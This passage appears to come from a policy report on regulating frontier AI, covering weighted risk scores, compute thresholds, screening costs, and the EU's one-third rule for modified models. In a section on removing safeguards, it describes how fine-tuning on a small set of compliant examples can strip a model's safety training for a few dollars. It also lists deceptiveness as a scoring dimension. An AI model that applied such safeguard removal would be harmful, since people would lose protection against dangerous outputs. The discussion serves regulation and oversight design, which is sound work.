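| How the developer made the model | Training compute 7%, architecture and size 7%, algorithmic efficiency 9%, training data 4%, novel architectures and hardware 7%, distributed training 6% | 40% |
| What the model can do | Emergent capabilities 11%, autonomy 11%, tool use 4% | 26% |
| How it behaves | Value alignment 8%, deceptiveness 8% | 16% |
| How people run and obtain it | Computation during use 9%, open-source access 9% | 18% |

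Watson aims to move away from judging models by compute, which has only 7% of the weight. Even so, how a developer made the model has more weight than the model's capabilities.

Suppose one model gets 10 points for both emergent capabilities and autonomy, and 2 for everything else. Its score is

0.22 × 10 + 0.78 × 2 = 3.76.

A model that gets 5 points on every dimension scores 5 overall. If duties began at 4.5, they would apply to that model but not to the one with extreme results on emergent capabilities and autonomy. Weighting all dimensions equally would not help, because it would lower the second model's score to 3.23. For both models to score the same, emergent capabilities and autonomy would need a combined weight of 37.5% instead of 22%.

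A developer could also lower its score without making its model safer. If the threshold were 5 and a model scored 5.2, training the next version at a single site might cut its points for distributed training from 6 to 2, which would lower the total by 0.24 to 4.96. Taken literally, the scales also give a model more points both for being better aligned with human values and for being deceptive, so a regulator would have to reverse one of the two scales.

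Watson does not derive the scoring weights or propose a score at which duties should begin. Someone would therefore have to justify counting a point for autonomy 2.75 times as much as a point for tool use. A company that publishes its model weights would ask why openness counts for more than training compute, and a safety group would reply that nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published.

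Statistics can't settle that argument. Principal component analysis, which supplies the benchmark index's weights, doesn't use data on harm. A regulator could choose the weights that best predict past harm, but that would take a record of serious harm from many models, and none exists. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which discusses accuracy requirements under the AI Act, treats combining several results into one number as partly a choice of values. Setting separate thresholds also involves such a choice, because a stricter threshold for one result gives it priority over the others. But separate thresholds make the choice easier to see, since voters can more easily argue about how much hacking ability to allow than about whether a weight of 11% should be 14%. Experts can judge how well each dimension is measured, but a legislature, or a regulator accountable to it, should decide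 how much each dimension matters.

### Screening 200 models

To compare the rules, suppose developers release 200 new models in a year, 10 of them dangerous. A compute threshold flags 8 of the dangerous models and 40 harmless ones. Also flagging models by a benchmark index adds the other 2 dangerous models and 10 more harmless ones. Of the 48 models that the compute threshold flags, the index also flags 6 dangerous and 15 harmless ones.

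A full test of dangerous capabilities costs $1 million per model. It identifies 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Which models get the full test | Tests | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models wrongly restricted | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that both measures flag | 21 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1.5 | $21 million |
| Those that compute flags | 48 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 4 | $48 million |
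| Those that either measure flags | 60 | 9 | 1 | 5 | $60 million |
| All of them | 200 | 9 | 1 | 19 | $200 million |

The fractions are averages. Adding the index to compute finds almost two additional dangerous models for $12 million in extra tests. At the $1,000 per benchmark that Hobbhahn and colleagues set as a limit, running the index's six benchmarks on all 200 models would cost $1.2 million, slightly more than one full test.

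Testing all 200 models finds no additional dangerous ones compared with testing only the 60 flagged models, but it wrongly restricts 14 more harmless ones. It also makes a positive result less reliable. When the regulator tests only the flagged models, 9 of the 14 positive results are correct, compared with 9 of 28 when it tests all 200, because most of the extra models are harmless and a tenth of those test positive.

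Testing every model might even find fewer dangerous ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, warns that a threshold that creates too much demand for audits may encourage auditors to rush. If rushed testers caught 80% of dangerous models instead of 90%, testing all 200 models would find 8 dangerous ones, compared with 9 from careful tests of the 60.

### How much a miss costs

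The best rule depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a false alarm costs $5 million, because the developer has to delay a release and add safeguards it didn't need. The total cost in millions of dollars is then

number of tests + (missed models × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × 5).

The last row of the next table adds the option of restricting all 60 flagged models without testing any. This row is based on the assumption that the restrictions prevent the harm.

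| Rule | A miss costs $10 million | A miss costs $100 million | A miss costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models that both measures flag | **$75 million** | $489 million | $4,629 million |
| Test models that compute flags | $96 million | $348 million | $2,868 million |
| Test models that either measure flags | $95 million | **$185 million** | $1,085 million |
| Test all models | $305 million | $395 million | $1,295 million |
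| Restrict models that either measure flags, without testing | $250 million | $250 million | **$250 million** |

If a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the strict rule is the best choice. If a miss is 20 times as bad, it is worth testing every model that either measure flags. If it is 200 times as bad, restricting all the flagged models would be better than testing them, because the full test clears one in ten dangerous models.

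That is a reasonable argument for attaching some precautions to a filter, as the AI Act does, but it depends on how burdensome those precautions are. If each false alarm cost $50 million, restricting all 60 models would cost $2.5 billion. Testing them first would cost about $1.3 billion, even if a miss cost $1 billion. If developers only had to send in a form, at a hypothetical $20,000 each, the 50 false alarms would cost $1 million altogether, so there would be no point in testing first.

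Testing all 200 models is never the cheapest option in this example because the two filters together flag every dangerous model, which real filters won't do. If the filters missed one, testing every model would catch it nine times out of ten, but it would also take 141 more tests and cause 14 more false alarms, at an extra cost of $211 million. That would be worth paying if missing a dangerous model cost more than about $234 million.

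Nobody knows how much missing a dangerous model would cost, or how many of next year's models will be dangerous, but some choices make sense across a wide range of estimates. In this example, testing every model that either measure flags is cheaper than relying on compute alone if a miss costs more than $9.4 million, which is low for a catastrophe.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues, much as Heim and Koessler do, for using compute to flag models for testing and basing restrictions on the test results. The example supports this approach but suggests adding a second way to select models for testing, besides compute, and light precautions for flagged models during testing.

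### The case for simple rules

Simple rules are predictable. A company can tell from its compute budget whether a threshold of 10^26 operations will apply to it, without guessing what an official will think of its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives predictability as one reason why laws usually rely on compute, revenue or spending.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for attaching evaluation and liability to "severe risk" without defining it. The framework also relies on tests that don't exist yet, which a government agency would develop later with the companies it measures. The institute compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a "critical" incident four years later.

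Simple rules can also be more accurate, which is less obvious. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, compared ways to predict which large banks would fail in the global financial crisis. Simple indicators, such as a bank's leverage (roughly, how much it had borrowed relative to its own capital), often did better than more complex ones. They explain such results with a formula:

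prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error from leaving out something important, variance is the error from fitting a rule too closely to the cases used to build it, and noise is the error that no rule can remove. A score with 13 weights may have little bias, but its variance can be large when there are only a few past cases to learn from. In simulations of how much capital banks need, simple methods could also do better than complex ones, especially when data were scarce and extreme losses were relatively common.

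Both conditions apply to AI catastrophes, for which there are hardly any data. Aikman and colleagues could check their indicators against banks that had failed, but nobody can check a compute threshold that way. Their results are a good reason to distrust an elaborate score, though they don't show that 10^25 or 10^26 is the right threshold.

They also tested "fast-and-frugal trees", short series of yes-or-no questions, which predicted bank failure about as well as standard statistical models that used more information. The first question in a tree for AI might be whether a model's training compute was above 10^26. If not, the second would be whether its benchmark index was above that of a reference model, and the third whether it passed a short test of hacking or weapons knowledge. A yes to any question would send the model for full testing. This is an any-one-suffices rule with the questions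 in a fixed order, starting with the easiest to answer. It avoids disputes over weights, although someone still has to choose the thresholds.

Adding questions makes a rule less simple, a problem also debated in financial regulation. The Bank of England's *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) announced a paper in which the Bank's Andrew Haldane argued that complex regulation may be poor at controlling crises. The Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2012) records that a participant named Liikanen, discussing the paper, asked whether simple limits should replace the complex rules or complement them. Liikanen said that using both would not be simple but could make sense. This is probably also the right view of combining compute thresholds with other measures.

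### The case for judgement

The strongest argument for discretion is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a fixed test protocol, with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to do only what is required, since a company that has passed the required test has no legal reason to look for dangers the test doesn't cover.

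Schuett and colleagues would therefore begin mostly with principles, have regulators and outside experts watch closely how companies apply them, and add more rules as knowledge improves. Their advice assumes, among other things, that safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them but have incentives that differ from the public's, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. It also assumes that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, more rules might be preferable.

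The assumption about legal uncertainty is plausible for a company with hundreds of lawyers but much less so for a start-up that doesn't know whether the law applies to it. The argument is also mainly about what developers must do, and it is weaker when applied to which developers a law covers. A law could use a simple threshold to decide who is covered and leave more to judgement when deciding what they must do.

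Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed private assessors, praises the FRONTIER Act for its flexible approach to testing. The bill sets a general standard of "adequate" mitigation of catastrophic risk and lets competing assessors improve their methods. But "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about that. The government could revoke the licence of an assessor whose work proved inadequate, but because catastrophes are rare, the evidence might come too late.

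Judgement can also correct a simple rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt companies that a threshold covers by mistake, which would be faster than the AI Act's procedure for contesting the label. In the invented example, if these experts cleared 25 of the 50 harmless models before testing, they would avoid 25 tests and 2.5 false alarms, saving $37.5 million. If they also cleared one dangerous model by mistake, and a miss costs $100 million, the expected loss would be $90 million. Quick exemptions are therefore worthwhile only if the experts very rarely clear a dangerous model, and an official under pressure from a large company may find it hard to be that strict.

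Procedural safeguards can reduce the risk of arbitrary decisions. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. These safeguards are sensible for a decision that no formula can make. However, the power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the secretary could not suspend a smaller model that was just as dangerous, even though judgement is most valuable in such a case.

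### Matching measures to aims

The heavier a duty is, the more a false alarm costs and the better the evidence should be. A law can therefore use simple measures for light duties and save judgement for the few decisions that could stop a release:

| Aim | Measures | How to combine them | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Training compute, planned AI spending | Either is enough | The company knows both before training, and a false alarm costs it only a form |
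| Transparency about severe risks | Training compute, AI spending | Both for a full safety framework; compute alone for a short report | A framework takes staff and money, but even a small developer can describe its model |
| Transparency about bias and influence | Number of users | Enough by itself | A weak model can have a large effect if millions of people use it |
| Outside testing | Training compute, benchmark index, short tests of dangerous skills | Any one is enough | A miss leaves a dangerous model unexamined, while testing every model would take up too many of the few skilled testers |
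| Release conditions | Full dangerous-capability tests, tests of safeguards | Expert judgement of both, with deadlines and a right of appeal; light precautions until the results arrive | A wrong restriction is expensive and a wrong release may be irreversible, so the decision needs evidence about the particular model |

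## Deciding when a model or a threshold must be reviewed

The evidence behind a release decision describes one version of a model, with particular tools and computing budget, on one date. AISI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, applies to that model with its safeguards off, in a network that nobody was monitoring. The result may stop being a good guide if OpenAI retrains the model, a customer connects it to better tools or companies improve their defences. A law therefore needs rules for reopening old assessments and for changing its thresholds.

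For AI systems that the AI Act sorts by use, review depends mainly on whether the use has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a system designed for an ordinary purpose and then moved into a high-risk area. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), part of the Joint Research Centre's collection, points out that this test is of little use for general-purpose models because they have no intended purpose.

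### The one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's developer and outside companies differently. Everything the developer builds from one large pre-training run counts as the same model, whether before or after release. If OpenAI made o1 by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the two would count as one model, although o1 is far better at mathematics.

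The developer must still assess the improvement, because a provider of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing the model for as long as it exists. But the Commission applies the August 2027 deadline to the whole lifecycle of models released before August 2025, so a company could apparently make large improvements to a model released in July 2025 and keep the later deadline.

An outside company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for this is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is

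3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP.

A company that modifies a model with systemic risk and crosses the threshold takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. If the original model has no systemic risk, the company's duties as the new provider cover only the modification. For example, it must document the data it added.

The Commission set the line relative to the original model's training compute because retraining a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than retraining a small one. If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the line is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In the example, a modifier who knows the original figure can use three times as much compute before reaching the line as one who doesn't.

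The rules also seem to leave a gap just below the main threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, and the first did not make the change, so it isn't clear which of them would have to notify the Commission.

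### Removing safeguards for a few dollars

The more serious problem is that some dangerous changes need hardly any compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that fine-tuning can disable a model's safety training. Suppose the model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has 400 billion parameters, and someone fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of examples in which it complies with harmful requests. By the usual formula, that takes

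6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP,

or about one part in 400,000 of the compute at the one-third line. At $35 million for 10^26 operations, the computing would cost about $8.

The Commission could still decide that such a change significantly affects systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only an indication and the guidelines require case-by-case assessment. It justifies that figure partly on the ground that a provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will affect the risk. The same reasoning supports leaving small changes with the original provider, which should foresee an $8 modification and so should assess its model on the assumption that someone will remove the safeguards.

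That is sensible for a developer who can still decide not to publish the weights, but it does less about someone who removes the safeguards and passes the model on. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose assessing a modification by how it changes the model instead of by how much compute it used. They offer a way to measure the distance between the old model and the new one. They see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and they leave the threshold to policymakers.

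Their preferred method starts from the ability levels that Burden and colleagues would measure in four areas, the last of which is quantitative and logical reasoning. Testers measure both models, find the difference in each area, ignore whether it is a gain or a loss, and add up the four differences. An alternative is to take only the largest difference. Here are four invented modifications:

| Modification | Change in the four levels | Sum | Largest |
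|---|---|---|---|
| General upgrade | +0.4, +0.4, +0.4, +0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Intensive mathematics training | 0, 0, +0.1, +0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Compression to save memory | −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Removal of safeguards | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it accounts for all four areas and handles a series of changes well. If a company makes five upgrades that each add 0.4 to the total in the same direction, the distance from the original is 2.0. A regulator that always compares the latest version with the first can therefore catch a large change split into small steps.

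The compressed model has a larger sum than the model trained on mathematics, even though it only got worse, so a regulator concerned with danger would want to keep the plus and minus signs to separate gains from losses.

Removing the safeguards produces no measured distance between the original model and the modified one. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of those tendencies but leave this to future work. So neither the one-third rule nor the main JRC proposal would detect the $8 modification, but a simple test of refusals would. If the original refused 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests and the modified version refuses 5%, the old safety assessment no longer applies.

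The other direct method compares the two models' answers question by question. Two models can have the same score and get different questions right, which a capability profile would miss. The measure, called CAPA, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose both models give the correct answer an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. If they were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on the correct answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 1.3% of the time, for a total of 65.3%. Observed agreement of 90% gives a CAPA of 0.71, and 70% gives 0.13. A score of 1 means both models always choose the same answer with complete confidence.

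This method can be aimed at one subject, such as virology, by choosing the questions. But the result depends heavily on that choice, and covering everything a general-purpose model does would take an impractical number of benchmarks. The method can also understate an important change, since a modified model might answer every easy question exactly as before but start solving the hardest ones.

Testing every modified model would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider signs of change that are easier to check: money spent, compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration. None of these is reliable for every kind of modification. Quantisation, which stores each parameter with less precision, involves no training compute but can alter behaviour. Some fine-tuning methods achieve similar results with much less compute than others. Removing a skill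 is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can produce very different degrees of change.

Researchers could take several models, apply one common method at different strengths, and test whether the strength predicts the change in the capability profile. For quantisation, they might store the parameters with 8, 6 and 4 bits. Where the prediction is good enough, regulators could rely on the strength of that method, which is easier to measure. This seems a better basis for a rule than a single fraction for all methods, but someone has to run the experiments, which would need to measure refusals as well as abilities.

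### More computation, more tools, more copies

A model can become more dangerous in use without any change to its parameters. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count better prompts, new tools or repeated attempts as modifications of the model. They also exclude notes that a chatbot stores about its user, because the notes only change the model's input. This definition is reasonable, but it means that a rule about modified models can't cover these changes.

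A small number of tests can miss a risk that becomes almost certain when many copies of a model run at once. If a model succeeds at a certain attack in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, testers who try 14 times have an 87% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who runs 1,000 copies has a better than 99.99% chance of at least one success. Copies that share what they learn could have an even higher chance.

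EU law covers part of this through the provider's continuing duties and through its rules on exemptions. A company that asks the Commission to exempt its model should describe the tools it expects the model to use. If the Commission agrees, the company must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. Connecting an exempted model to a powerful set of hacking tools would presumably be such a change. But the 10^25 threshold itself does not count the computation a model uses when it runs. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one attempt might need only 10^24 if the model can reason longer or try repeatedly.

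Ansari asks which controls a regulator could apply at that stage, and rates 20 of them by whether the technology exists. The ratings rely mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon:

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | 15 | Counting the tokens in each request, identifying account holders, limiting requests, filtering answers, restricting what agents may do, suspending access |
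| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran; logs of which parts of a model handled a request |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; a hardware certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy use per request as a warning sign |

Most existing controls are ones companies already need for billing, security or customer service. The missing controls would let an outsider verify what a company reports. Mathematical proofs work for small models, but for the largest ones they take far too much time and computation to be commercially practical. Secure hardware is already on sale, but companies haven't built it into the services customers use to reach their models.

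"In commercial use" means only that a company sells the technology, and a regulator may not be able to rely on it. For example, publishing test results counts as one of the 15, although readers have to take the company's word for them. A second person independently rated seven of the controls, giving five the same rating and the other two a rating one step more cautious, so the ratings are reasonable but not precise.

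Ansari judges 13 of the 20 controls adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, three against a state-level user, and none against a state that runs models on its own computers. Nearly all the controls rely on a cooperative company to manage the user's access to the model, and there may be no such company if the user has downloaded the weights.

Someone who fine-tunes a model can train away its refusals, but separate filters, account limits and suspensions still work if that person doesn't control the service. This is a good reason to treat fine-tuning through a developer's own service more leniently than fine-tuning of downloaded weights.

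Token counts look like the most practical trigger for a new assessment. AISI stopped one series of tests at 100 million tokens per attempt. If a customer used 50 billion tokens on a single piece of software, the tests would be little guide to what the model could do there. The developer could see that use in its billing records without reading the customer's text, which matters because, as Ansari notes, monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. An attacker could split the work among 500 accounts, so the developer would also have to look for accounts that act together. Any fixed number of tokens would go out of date as models became able to do more with fewer, just as training thresholds do.

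A rule would also have to define any control it names. Amazon sells a filter that customers can configure, Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, and OpenAI's free Moderation API checks only the text that a customer's software sends to it. A law that required only "output filtering" could mean any of these.

### Who updates the thresholds

The thresholds in the law also need revision, and the three procedures on offer differ in speed and authority:

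| | European Commission | California Department of Technology | Capability index by Hobbhahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can change | The 10^25 threshold, plus new benchmarks and indicators | Nothing directly; it recommends new definitions | The benchmarks and the passing score |
| How often | When necessary | Every year from 2027 | Every six months |
| Who decides | The Commission, by delegated act | The legislature | The enforcement authority, if it adopts the index |

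A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law when that law gives it the power to do so. The Commission therefore has the strongest power but no timetable for using it, and Ansari still listed 10^25 as the European threshold in September 2026. California has a timetable, but its agency can only advise. The six-monthly schedule is a non-binding proposal by outside experts.

If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, a threshold could be nine times too high by the time it changes when recommendations are made yearly and the legislature takes another year to enact them. Ansari points to rules against money laundering, where authorities adjust the reporting thresholds over time instead of fixing them in legislation.

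Frequent revision makes compliance harder for developers, who may start training under one threshold and finish under another. A law could reduce this problem by applying the threshold in force when training began, at least for duties based on compute. But if testers later discover a dangerous ability, the date training began shouldn't matter.

The Commission can change the one-third rule more easily than the threshold in the Act, because the rule is only in non-binding guidelines. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience, technology or the market makes this necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. The one-third rule seems a good place to start, because removing a model's safeguards takes so little compute.

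### Fixed and moving lines

A threshold that adjusted automatically, for example by staying at a set distance from the best current model, would not need manual updates. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities works roughly like this, and the European Commission expects the level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve.

A moving line keeps a regulator's attention on the newest models, but it can release a model that is no less dangerous than before. Suppose a law covers any model that takes over a standard test network at least half as often as the best model does. Another law covers any model that succeeds at least 25% of the time. Model A succeeds in 30% of attempts and doesn't change:

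| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model's success rate | 40% | 90% |
| Moving line | 20% | 45% |
| Model A's success rate | 30% | 30% |
| Does the moving line cover model A? | Yes | No |
| Does the fixed line of 25% cover model A? | Yes | Yes |

Model A can become an attacker's best choice once the law stops covering it, even if a better model is available, because the law still requires safeguards on the better model. Suppose 90% of attempts with the better model would succeed without safeguards, and its safeguards stop 90% of attacks. Then 100 attempts produce 100 × 90% × 10% = 9 successes. While the law covered model A, its safeguards stopped 80% of attacks, and 100 attempts produced 6 successes. If its developer drops the safeguards once they are no longer compulsory, 100 attempts produce 30.

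The AI Act limits this problem in practice. The 10^25 presumption is fixed, and age does not automatically exempt a model from it. But if a provider contests the classification, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. The provider of a new model in 2028 with the same abilities as model A would therefore have a better case for exemption than model A's provider had in 2027, though the Commission could still designate the new model on other criteria.

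A fixed threshold has the opposite problem. By 2028, dozens of ordinary models might succeed more than 25% of the time, too many for a regulator with few testers to examine closely. The regulator could supervise the older ones more lightly while still requiring their safeguards, since keeping an existing filter running costs much less than a new round of expert tests.

Regulators should also be able to lift the duties that apply to a model if it has become less dangerous because its targets have better defences. Testers could run model A again on an up-to-date network, and a success rate of 3% would be a good reason to lift them.
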